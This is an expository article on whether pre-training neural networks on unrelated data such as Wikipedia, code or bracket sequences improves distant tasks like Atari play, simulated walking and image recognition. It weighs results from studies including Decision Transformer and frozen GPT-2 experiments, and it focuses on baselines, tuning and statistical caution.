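# Does pre-training on unrelated data help with distant tasks? Wikipedia, source code, Atari games and commonsense reasoning

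## What distant transfer means and how it is measured

Pre-training is the first phase of a neural network's training, in which it trains on a large body of data before learning its intended task. The two phases usually have something obvious in common, such as when a network that will sort customer complaints first trains on ordinary prose. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) trained a small network on two seemingly unrelated kinds of data, first Wikipedia articles and then recordings of the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network scored higher at Breakout than one of the same type that had started from random weights.

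Distant transfer is an improvement on a target task from training on data that shares neither the task's subject matter nor its form of input. Whether a result counts as distant transfer depends partly on how the networks work, but more on what the improvement is measured against.

### How one network takes text, pixels or joint angles

Most of these experiments use a transformer, a network that takes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and computes a new vector at each position from a weighted mix of that position and the earlier ones. A step called attention sets the weights. Each position produces a "query" and a "key", and the more closely one position's query matches another's key, the more the second position contributes to the first one's new vector.

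Language models learn by next-token prediction. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. At every position, the transformer then outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss, the number that training is meant to lower, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The text needs no labels, so an encyclopedia can serve as training data unchanged.

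The transformer's layers receive only vectors, whatever the vectors stand for. To apply them to a simulated robot, researchers replace the token table with a learned matrix that turns the robot's joint angles and speeds into a vector of the right length. For a game screen, they use a small image-processing network instead. Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained network further on the target task. Researchers may update all the weights, or freeze the transformer's own weights and train only the new input and output layers.

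### Recorded play as a sequence

Reinforcement learning is learning to act so as to collect as much reward as possible, normally by trying actions and observing the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of recorded play. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) explain in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is harder because, when the program selects an action that the recorded player did not take, the reward for that action is unknown and the program cannot try it to correct a wrong estimate.

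Standard methods estimate how much future reward each action is worth. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dropped that estimate and treated recorded play as a sequence to predict, much like a sentence. Their key quantity is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Suppose a recorded game lasts three steps and yields rewards of 2, 0 and 3. The return-to-go is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 at the first step, 0 + 3 = 3 at the second, and 3 at the third. Writing s for the state of the game and a for the action taken, the record becomes

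5, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 3, s₃, a₃

In training, the network receives this sequence up to a given state and outputs an action, and the loss measures how far that action is from the recorded one. During play, the future rewards are not yet known, so the user enters a desired total instead, say 5. The network outputs an action, the game gives a reward of 2, and the program subtracts that from the target and feeds back 3 with the new state. This repeats until the game ends. The training recordings include good and bad play, each labelled with its outcome, so a high target tends to produce the actions that went with high scores. For Breakout, Chen and colleagues set the target at 90, roughly the best total in their data, and gave the network the last 30 steps, which makes 90 vectors.

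The resemblance to language modelling makes the Wikipedia experiment possible. In both cases, a transformer predicts the next item from everything before it, so layers trained on one task can be used for the other without changing their structure.

The Decision Transformer is not necessarily the best way to play. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its central limitation is that it often fails at stitching, which means combining a recording of a route from A to B with another from B to C to get from A to C. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared it with a much simpler method, which keeps only the best tenth of the recordings and trains a simple network to imitate them. On nine simulated-walking datasets in which the reward arrives only at the end, the simpler method averaged 78.2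 against the Decision Transformer's 75.4 and scored higher on seven, with half the parameters and about a third of the training time. A pre-trained Decision Transformer that beats an untrained one is therefore evidence about pre-training, but it may still lose to a simpler method that uses no pre-training.

### Two test beds and one scale

The Atari recordings come from Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, who trained five copies of DQN, an earlier game-playing network, on each of 60 games and recorded all of their play. Each copy produced about 50 million steps per game, including its early, unskilled play. Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps each from Breakout, Qbert, Pong and Seaquest, or 1% of what one copy recorded per game.

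The usual data source for simulated walking is *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which pairs recorded behaviour with a simulator for testing. Its walking bodies include Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the recordings come in several grades. For the "medium" grade, Fu and colleagues trained a controller part of the way and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything the controller did while training to that level, which for Walker2d is only about 100,000 steps. "Medium-expert" mixes mediocre and expert behaviour in equal parts, totalling two million steps.

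Raw scores on these tasks are not comparable with one another, so researchers rescale them:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random)

Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and the reference expert gets 100. For D4RL's walkers the expert is a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same formula. For Atari the expert is a professional player, and the normalised value of a game point varies widely between games. In Breakout, random play scores 2 and the professional 30, so the Decision Transformer's 76.9 becomes 100 × (76.9 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 267.5. In Seaquest the references are 68 and 42,055, so the Decision Transformer's 1,129 points become only 2.5. One additional point in Breakout adds 3.6 to the normalised score, more than the network's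 entire normalised score in Seaquest, so an average over such games depends mostly on Breakout.

### Three meanings of "helps"

In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) listed five ways to measure transfer and found drawbacks in each. For distant transfer, it is enough to distinguish three claims: that the network learns faster, that it ends with a higher score, and that it needs less data from the target task.

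Faster learning is the easiest benefit to show. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) pre-trained an image classifier on a large set of labelled photographs and fine-tuned it on other image collections. It came close to its best accuracy after an average of 26 passes through the new data, while a network trained from scratch took 444, about 17 times as many. But on two of the collections, cars and aircraft, the two networks finished at about the same accuracy. The size of such a speedup also depends on the level of performance the experimenter sets as the target, and Taylor and Stone point out that this choice can be arbitrary.

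The claim that pre-training raises a model's final score is stronger than the claim that it speeds up learning, and it is easy to get wrong because a slow learner looks like a poor one if training stops too early. Object detectors, for example, were commonly pre-trained on labelled photographs. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained the same detectors from random weights, keeping the settings tuned for the pre-trained version and changing only the length of training. The results were no worse, even with a tenth of the training data. Pre-training had mostly sped up learning rather than improved final accuracy.

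The third claim concerns data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pre-trained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and worked out how much additional Python a network trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. For a model of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the answer was about a thousand times as much again. Where target data is scarce, the saving followed a simple formula:

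D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_T is the amount of Python data that pre-training saved, D_F is the amount used in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The fitted exponents were 0.18 for α and 0.38 for β. Because α is well below 1, the benefit shrinks relative to the amount of fine-tuning data as that amount grows. Ten times as much Python cuts the multiplier by a factor of 6.6. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse with pre-training than without it. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification" and acknowledged that better tuning might have fixed it.

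*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a ceiling. Its formula for the loss after p units of pre-training data and f units of fine-tuning data is

L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

More pre-training shrinks the first term in the bracket towards zero but does not change G, the "transfer gap". Only target data can reduce G's contribution to the loss. E is the loss that remains however much data is used. G is likely to be large when the two kinds of data have little in common, which is a reason to look for distant transfer mainly where target data is scarce. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes existing results as showing that starting a Decision Transformer from a language model helps especially when rewards are rare and there are few recordings.

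In ordinary reinforcement learning, the first and third claims are nearly the same, since an agent gathers its data by playing and less time means less data. They differ in the offline setting, where the recordings are fixed in advance. A network that learns in half the updates saves computing time there, but doesn't reduce the number of recorded games needed.

### What a fair comparison requires

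The most important check is whether the from-scratch baseline was tuned as carefully as the pre-trained model. Baseline scores can vary widely with code and settings, even when the method is the same. On the medium-expert recordings for HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues reported 86.8 for the plain Decision Transformer. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a best score of 67.2 for the same method, rerun with another group's code and slightly different settings. A study that copied the higher figure would have to beat a baseline almost 20 points above the one it would get by running the method itself. On other datasets, the copied figure could just as easily be too low, which would make the new method look better than it is.

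Part of the spread comes from chance. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data, and researchers repeat runs with several seeds to see how much the results vary. Chen and colleagues used three seeds. Their average Breakout score of 267.5 has a standard deviation of 97.5, so the average is uncertain by roughly 56 points, and a 20-point lead for a rival method would be weak evidence that it was better. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that trustworthy median scores on a different Atari benchmark took 50 to 100 runs, more than most groups can afford.

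Results also depend on whether a paper reports the best score or the final one. Researchers typically test a network every few thousand updates, and many report the highest score from the run. The highest of twenty noisy measurements is partly luck, and reporting it most favors methods whose scores vary widely. Picking the best version of the network also requires testing it in the real game, which the offline setting forbids. Fu and colleagues similarly warn about tuning a method's settings in the simulator. In the 2023 rerun, the plain Decision Transformer averaged 82.0 over twelve datasets by its best scores and 67.7 by its final ones. Its final score on HalfCheetah was 44.9, about half of what Chen and colleagues had published.

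The total amount of training also matters, because a pre-trained network has already been trained on more data than the network it is compared with. Taylor and Stone distinguish studies that count this earlier training from studies that ignore it, and found that most ignore it. Ignoring it is reasonable for someone who downloads a finished model for free, but less reasonable for someone who wants to know what caused the gain, since the cause might just be more training of any kind. Experiments that add source code to a body of text have a related problem. If the amount of text stays the same, the total grows. If the total stays fixed, code replaces some of the text, and the result mixes the effect of more code with the effect of less text.

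A content control most directly tests what causes the gain from pre-training. The experimenter replaces the unrelated data with data that lacks its content, such as random sequences of symbols, and keeps the network and the procedure the same. If the gain remains, the content was not needed for it, although pre-training may still be worth doing. If the gain disappears, the content or the structure of the data mattered, but further controls are needed to tell which. Wikipedia, for example, differs from random symbols in its facts, but also in its grammar, its repetitions and the dependencies between words many lines apart.

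### Unrelated data and data in another form

All this assumes that the first body of data is unrelated to the task, which is easy to claim too quickly. Text about video games differs in form from a recording of play, but it has the same subject. An encyclopedia may well explain that a ball bounces off a paddle, and a strategy guide certainly will. Hernandez and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with English and Python, and they added an appendix on the concern that their English text already contained small amounts of Python.

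A shared subject between the pre-training data and the task matters less when the network has no way to use it. When a Wikipedia-trained transformer receives Breakout through a new input layer, nothing connects the vector for the word "ball" with the vectors that come from the screen, so a sentence about bouncing balls has no obvious way to help it move the paddle. A large language model that reads a written description of the same screen can use such sentences, so a gain there may come only from ordinary knowledge of games.

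## A language model applied to images, list arithmetic and proteins

*Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) reported one of the first tests of whether training on language helps with data that contains no words. The team started from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and had trained only on web text, and kept nearly all of its weights fixed. They fed it images, strings of bits, arithmetic on lists and protein sequences through a new input layer, so it could not use the word representations it had learned. Any gain had to come from how the trained layers process sequences or from a more general property of their weights.

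### Freezing nearly everything

Each GPT-2 layer combines attention with a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Lu and colleagues froze both parts in all 12 layers. They trained new input and output layers, the position embeddings (vectors that mark where an item stands in the sequence) and the layer norms, which rescale the vectors. These made up about 106,000 of 117 million parameters, or 0.09%. The new input and output layers each handle one position at a time, so only the attention weights learned from text could combine information from different parts of an image.

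There were seven tasks:

- **Bit memory:** the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then a copy of one of them with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the whole string.
- **Bit XOR:** it receives two strings of five bits and marks the positions where they differ.
- **ListOps:** it works out nested list operations. The largest of 4, 3, 1, 0 and "the smaller of 2 and 3", for example, is 4.
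- **MNIST:** it identifies handwritten digits.
- **CIFAR-10:** it sorts small photographs into ten classes. Here, as in MNIST, each image arrives as 64 patches.
- **Single-pixel CIFAR-10:** the same photographs arrive in greyscale as a line of 1,024 separate pixels, so the network has to discover which pixels are neighbours.
- **Protein folds:** it assigns a chain of amino acids to one of 1,195 folds.

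The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the "matched random" control, Lu and colleagues drew random weights for each layer with the same average and spread as GPT-2's trained weights in that layer.

| Task | Frozen, trained on text | Frozen, random | Frozen, matched random | Fully trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
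| ListOps | 38.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
| Single-pixel CIFAR-10 | 38.6 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 9 |

The frozen language model beat the frozen random network on six tasks and tied on the seventh. The random network scored 75.8% on bit memory, which is about what guessing would give, since half the bits are visible and guessing gets half of the rest right. The language model also learned faster on most tasks. It needed about a fortieth as many updates on XOR and a third or a quarter as many on bit memory, ListOps and MNIST, but it was no faster on CIFAR-10 or proteins.

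The language model performed about as well as fully trained networks. The headline comparison for CIFAR-10 was 72.1% against 70.3% for a fully trained network, but the 72.1% came from a larger GPT-2 with 36 layers. Lu and colleagues took the results as support for "universal computation", by which they meant "the ability to learn representations for predictive learning across diverse modalities" (types of data, such as text or images).

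The results with matched random weights complicate that claim. These weights contain nothing that GPT-2 learned except the typical size of its weights, yet they recovered the whole gain on bit memory, most of it on ListOps and MNIST, and half of it on proteins. On both versions of CIFAR-10 they did worse than ordinary random weights, so Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple change to the starting weights could not replace pre-training. That seems right for the photographs, but on the other tasks much of the advantage over ordinary random weights came from the typical size of the weights.

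Pre-training on images sometimes worked better than pre-training on text. A frozen transformer trained on labelled photographs reached 72.5% on CIFAR-10 and 43.0% on the single-pixel version, ahead of GPT-2 on both. It reached only 7.5% on proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins are more like language because they consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar.

The last column of the table was the weakest part of the study. Lu and colleagues had trouble training a 12-layer network from scratch on small datasets, so they used a three-layer one for CIFAR-10. For ListOps, single-pixel CIFAR-10 and proteins, they copied published results for other networks. On proteins, the frozen random network slightly outscored the fully trained one, which suggests that the latter's 9% was a weak baseline. When they unfroze and trained all of the pre-trained GPT-2, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from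 68.2% to 32.9%, but they acknowledged that they had not adjusted the training settings for this test.

### One learning rate for every network

The learning rate, which determines how far the weights move after each batch, was the setting that mattered. The network learns slowly if the rate is too low, while too high a rate makes each correction overshoot and training can collapse. Lu and colleagues used 0.001 for every transformer they trained, except on proteins, where they found that 0.0001 worked better.

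In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) reran four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They tested all four combinations of pre-trained or random starting weights and frozen or trainable layers, using the same 12-layer GPT-2. They ran each combination with three seeds and picked the learning rate on a validation set, meaning examples held back from both training and the final test. Lu and colleagues released code with no validation set and appear to have used one seed per setting.

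Rothermel and colleagues also fixed two faults in the ListOps data. The problems run from 500 to 2,000 symbols, but the software had cut them off at 512 and had dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve. These are the average accuracies at the best learning rate for each combination:

| Task | Frozen, random | Frozen, pre-trained | Unfrozen, random | Unfrozen, pre-trained |
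|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.9 | 46.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Single-pixel CIFAR-10 | 44.2 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 67.8 |

On every task, both unfrozen networks beat both frozen ones. The pre-trained, unfrozen GPT-2 rose from 32.9% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10. The original ranking had come from the learning rate. A rate of 0.001 is just below the point where the accuracy of the unfrozen networks drops sharply, but the frozen ones, which train only 0.09% of their weights, tolerate it. On single-pixel CIFAR-10, any lower rate would have reversed the order. On ListOps, the ranking of the four combinations changed with each rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

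Tuning also changed the comparison between the two frozen networks. On MNIST, the gap between text-trained and random weights shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, because the random network had needed a better learning rate. On single-pixel CIFAR-10, the gap grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. GPT-2's frozen layers are clearly more useful than random ones for some tasks. But freezing is optional and hurts performance, so an advantage over frozen random layers doesn't show that pre-training is worthwhile.

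Comparing the two unfrozen columns shows how much pre-training helps on distant tasks. It made no difference on CIFAR-10, and on ListOps the pre-trained network was 1.3 points behind, which is within the noise. On MNIST it was 0.3 points ahead, a small but consistent gain that removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. Only single-pixel CIFAR-10 showed a large benefit, 5.8 points by the table (the paper's text gives 4.8). A GPT-2 variant with half as many layers showed the same 5.8-point gap.

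Some of that benefit may come from faster training. On single-pixel CIFAR-10, the unfrozen, pre-trained network needed 53,000 updates to match the best frozen result, while the randomly initialized one needed 180,000. When training stopped at 300,000 updates, the pre-trained network classified 91.0% of its training images correctly and the randomly initialized one 74.1%. Longer training might have narrowed the gap on new images too. On ListOps, however, the pre-trained network took nearly twice as many updates as the randomly initialized one to reach the same accuracy.

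Rothermel and colleagues left out the protein task because the released code did not support it, so the original study's finding that a language model outdoes a purpose-trained network on proteins still depends on that 9% baseline.

### Newer language models, larger image sets

Later studies have mostly found gains for images, though usually small ones. In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) froze only one layer, taken from Meta's language model LLaMA. They added it to the end of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained everything else as usual. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 81.7% for the largest of three networks, and by 0.6 and 1.1 points for the two smaller ones. Recognition of actions in video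 improved by about a point, while results on 3D shapes were mixed. The extra layer also makes the network bigger, but based on further tests, Pang and colleagues attribute the gain to the text-trained layer rather than the added size.

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, came closest to repeating the unfrozen comparison. They trained networks on images, starting from either language-model weights or random ones, again with a new input layer. GPT-2's pretrained weights raised accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 (from 86.0% to 87.1%), 2.4 on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, and 2.3 on ImageNet. Those of the larger LLaMA-3.2-1B raised it by 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 on CIFAR-100.

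There is reason to be cautious about the large gains. Luo and Shen state a single learning rate for their experiments, 0.001, which had produced misleading results in the 2021 study. They varied it in one test, but that test trained only a simple classifier on top of finished networks. The LLaMA network scored 79.7% on CIFAR-10 when started from random weights, well below the smaller GPT-2's 86.0%. This would be expected if the larger network was badly tuned or overfitted the small dataset. The gain of 9.7 points may therefore be due as much to a poorly trained baseline as to the transfer of language weights.

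In another experiment, they gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so the model could succeed only by memorising them. GPT-2 learned 93.9% of the labels with language weights and 34.2% with random weights. Knowledge about the world, or even about images, doesn't help with memorising arbitrary labels, so this result suggests that the language weights were easier to train. The advantage was much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, where the figures were 95.3% and 94.2%.

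Pre-training on text does not always help with images. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) trained a network to process images by predicting their captions, using a billion training samples. Starting from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, did not give better visual representations than starting from scratch. The proposed explanation is that a network that already predicts text well can lower its loss on captions without learning much from the images. Target data was also plentiful, and pre-training generally helps least in that case.

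Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*, studied transfer in a different direction, from images to other data. They fine-tuned an image network on a new task and tested how well it could still tell photographs apart. Fine-tuning on pictures projected onto a sphere preserved or improved this ability. Fine-tuning on sound clips or on electrical signals from arm muscles damaged it, which Ma and colleagues took as a sign that the network had reused less of what it had learned. They also cite earlier work in which training from scratch beat ordinary fine-tuning on some tasks of this kind.

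### Brackets in place of text

If pre-training on language helps with images, a control that replaces the language with meaningless data can test whether the language was needed. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, training vision transformers on sequences of brackets before showing them any images. The sequences used 64 kinds of bracket, which had to close in the right order. The network had to fill in hidden closing brackets, which required keeping track of which brackets were still open. This warm-up took 1% of the training budget.

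Accuracy on ImageNet then rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. CIFAR-10 improved by 1.5 points and CIFAR-100 by 3.5. These gains are about as large as those Luo and Shen found for GPT-2, though the networks differ, so the results are not strictly comparable. They show that gains of this size do not require words, facts or grammar from any human language.

The benefit depended on the structure of the sequences. When Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the brackets, which kept the symbols but broke the nesting, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell to 67.2%, below the 68.5% of a network with no warm-up. Sequences that simply repeated themselves gave 66.4%. Shuffling the network's weights after the warm-up removed most of the benefit, lowering accuracy from 72.0% to 69.5%. The size of the weights therefore accounted for little of the gain here, unlike in much of the 2021 frozen study.

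Starting weights set by a formula can do almost as well as pre-training on brackets, however. Both this study and a follow-up, *Procedural Core* (Shinnick, Internò and colleagues, 2026), tested "mimetic" weights, which are set without any pre-training data so that the attention layers resemble those of trained transformers. In the follow-up, averaged over three seeds, ordinary random weights reached 77.6% on ImageNet, the bracket warm-up 79.4% and the mimetic weights 79.5%. A third method, which trained a small network of about a million parameters on brackets and copied its weights repeatedly to fill a network of 85 million, reached 79.8%. The last three results differ by less than the variation between seeds. For image classification, then, much of the benefit of pre-training on unrelated data seems to come from a better arrangement of the starting weights, which can be produced in several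 ways.

### Which texts help a model answer questions about pictures

Unlike all of these experiments, most systems that combine language and vision keep the language model's vocabulary. A separate network turns the picture into vectors, and a small connecting layer passes them to the language model, which answers questions in words. Gains in these systems may come from ordinary knowledge, but researchers can run a different test by changing the training text to see which kinds help.

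In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single type of source, such as code, law, literature or medicine. They then connected each model to the same image network, fine-tuned it on captions and questions, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. One group of tests, called "vision-centric", covers counting, spatial relations, depth and visual puzzles. The models that scored highest on these tests, all above 42%, had trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, or writing about the arts and food.

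Text about art and food describes how things look, so its usefulness is less surprising than that of code. Han and colleagues used another language model to label passages by content, then varied the mixture. Scores rose as the share of "reasoning" text (code, mathematics and science) increased, until it made up about 75% of the total. Text describing the visual world helped at first, but its benefit levelled off quickly. The pattern for reasoning-heavy questions held with three image networks. For general recognition and reading text in images, the best single source was an ordinary web crawl, and results depended more on the image network and the fine-tuning data.

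Average scores across the 30 mixtures ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the best mixture had 60% reasoning and 15% visual text. Han and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so they did not measure how much the scores vary by chance. The steady trends across many models are therefore more convincing than the exact proportions of the best mixture.

Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. As the share of code-reasoning text rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of explanations that another language model judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and the explanations' average length grew more than sixfold. They say some of the extra length may be a stylistic habit picked up from code.

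As a final check, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used a mixture chosen for language tasks, with 20% code and 5% mathematics. The other used 35% code and 10% mathematics, with less literature and web text. The second model scored 38.6% on the picture questions, against 37.3% for the first. General questions improved by 2.7 points and questions on reading text and charts by 2.1, but vision-centric questions, where code had looked most useful in the smaller experiments, improved by only 0.3. The second model was also slightly better at language tasks, so some of its advantage with pictures may come from being a better language model overall.

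Part of any such score does not depend on the images. Han and colleagues added a training stage that used the questions without their pictures, and the models' later scores with pictures rose by about 0.9 points, or two-thirds of the difference between the two mixtures. Scores rose most on knowledge questions and fell on reading text in images. The models had become better at guessing from a question's wording what the picture probably showed.

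## Wikipedia pre-training for Atari and simulated walking

Recorded play suits a language model better than photographs do, because the Decision Transformer already treats it as a sequence to predict from left to right. Reid and colleagues therefore tested whether a network first trained to predict Wikipedia text would predict a player's actions better than one that started from random weights. They reported higher scores and training that was three to six times faster. The evidence is much stronger for simulated walking than for Atari.

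### Four pre-trained networks

For their main network, they trained a small three-layer transformer, the same size as the Decision Transformer, for six hours on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. Because the two networks are the same size, extra parameters cannot explain a difference in their scores. They also tested GPT-2, the 12-layer language model from the frozen-weights experiments, which has about 124 million parameters and was trained on far more text.

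The other two networks came from work on images. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions. Reid and colleagues kept only CLIP's text encoder, which processes captions from left to right, because its image encoder looks at a whole picture at once and so does not suit a task where the network must not see later steps. The fourth network, iGPT, has the same kind of transformer as GPT-2, but OpenAI trained it on pictures. They shrank each picture, unrolled it into a line of pixels and trained the network to predict the next pixel. GPT-2 and iGPT share a design and a training objective, and differ mainly in whether their sequences contain text or pixels.

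All four models received recorded play through new input layers, one each for the return-to-go, the state and the action, and predicted the next action through a new output layer. Fine-tuning updated the whole network, including the pre-trained weights.

### Two additional training terms

The new input layers start out random, so the vectors they produce need not resemble the word vectors that the transformer learned to process. Reid and colleagues added a term to the loss to bring the two closer. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

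L_cos = − Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(Iᵢ, Eⱼ)

Here Iᵢ is an input vector and Eⱼ is a word vector. For each input, the program finds the most similar word vector, and training turns the input further towards it. The choice doesn't depend on the word's meaning, so a knee angle could end up as close to "river" as to "leg". To save computation, the program groups the word vectors into clusters and compares the inputs with the cluster centres.

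The second term continues the language modelling. During fine-tuning, the network still receives Wikipedia text and still has to predict the next token, which discourages its weights from drifting away from what they learned. The full loss is

L = L_action + λ₁ · L_cos + λ₂ · L_LM

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each extra term counts.

Removing either term lowered the scores only slightly. This makes the main comparison easier to interpret, because the Decision Transformer used neither term in training. If the terms had mattered a great deal, the experiment would have tested their effect as much as the effect of pre-training.

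Later work also gives little reason to think that treating the inputs as words is important. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on the same idea and tried a more literal version of it, in which they rounded each number to one of 512 values and started the vectors for those values from GPT-2's vectors for digits. This worked well with all the recordings but poorly with only a few, where help from language should have been most valuable. They kept the language-modelling term, but it clearly raised scores only in a simulated kitchen, where it stopped performance from declining late in training.

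### The Atari scores

On Atari, the small network pre-trained on Wikipedia scored higher than the Decision Transformer in all four games. The scores below are normalised, and the figure after ± is the spread over three seeds. The last column uses those spreads to estimate how much the difference could vary by chance.

| Game | Wikipedia network | Decision Transformer | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
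|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 280.3 ± 63.7 | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 12.8 | 67 |
| Qbert | 22.3 ± 9.3 | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Pong | 112.3 ± 7.2 | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

None of these differences is large enough to be treated as real, which normally requires at least twice the standard error, and closer to three times with so few runs. The lead in Breakout is about a fifth of its standard error and amounts to fewer than four points in the game. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from Wikipedia pre-training, with no benefit, and in Breakout even with a sizeable loss.

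The best argument for a real effect is that all four differences favor the pre-trained network. If pre-training made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in 16. But this calculation assumes that the two columns differ only in pre-training. Reid and colleagues copied the Decision Transformer's Atari scores from Chen and colleagues instead of running it themselves, so a difference in code or settings could have shifted the scores on all four games in the same direction.

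Changing a setting can easily produce a difference this large. In *Decision Transformer vs. Decision Mamba* (Yan, 2024), the from-scratch Decision Transformer's average Breakout score varies from 208 to 267, depending on how many past steps the network receives. That range is more than four times the lead of the network pre-trained on Wikipedia.

On one of the games, Qbert, an older method from 2020 called conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 104.2, compared with 22.3 for the Wikipedia network. CQL estimates how much future reward each action will bring and deliberately lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings. Switching to CQL would have raised the Qbert score much more than pre-training on Wikipedia.

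### The walking scores

The walking results are better supported. Reid and colleagues used nine datasets, one for each combination of the three simulated bodies (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) and the three grades of recording. The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, the small Wikipedia network 78.3 and GPT-2 80.1.

The researchers copied the baseline scores for walking too, but this time they also ran the Decision Transformer themselves. It averaged 74.5, almost exactly the published figure, so copying does not explain the gap. They also ran comparisons with ten seeds, which they did not do for Atari. A gain of four or five points is still modest, and there was little room to improve where the recordings already contained expert behaviour. On the medium-expert recordings, GPT-2 scored 108.9 on Walker2d, against 108.1 for the Decision Transformer, and 110.9 against 107.6 on Hopper. The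 gain was larger on HalfCheetah, at 91.8 against 86.8.

The image model averaged 3.7, barely better than random movement, even though it had the same kind of transformer as GPT-2 and had also learned by predicting the next item in a sequence. This seemed to show that the benefit of pre-training depends on the data. Later work has suggested that problems during fine-tuning were part of the reason for the low score.

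Shi and colleagues found that a model pre-trained on images does not always do badly. They tested iGPT on three Atari games, freezing its pre-trained weights and training a small number of added ones. It averaged 113.6 over six comparisons, close to the Decision Transformer's 117.7, while GPT-2 in the same set-up averaged 165.6. On Breakout with all the recordings, iGPT scored 454.5 and the Decision Transformer 402.8. On Pong with a tenth of the recordings, iGPT scored only 0.7 and the Decision Transformer 87.1. These results do not contradict the walking study, which tested a different task and used a different training method. But the 3.7 in that study comes from iGPT fine-tuned in one particular way, so it does not establish that pre-training on images is useless.

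### Larger networks and frozen ones

Pre-training also seemed to make larger networks usable. In experiments by Reid and colleagues, enlarging the transformer did not by itself raise scores, but GPT-2 scored slightly higher (by 1.8 points) than the much smaller Wikipedia network. GPT-2 had also trained on much more text, so the difference could come from network size, the amount of text or both.

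The trend soon stopped. Shi and colleagues found that a larger version of GPT-2 did slightly better on a few tasks. They then tried Meta's much larger LLaMA with several training methods, and none gave a substantial improvement. If the benefit came from skill at language, LLaMA should have done clearly better.

Scores fell when Reid and colleagues froze the transformer's weights and trained only the layers around it. Pre-training on Wikipedia gave the network a useful starting point, but its weights still needed further training on recorded play. Rothermel and colleagues had found the same for images and list arithmetic.

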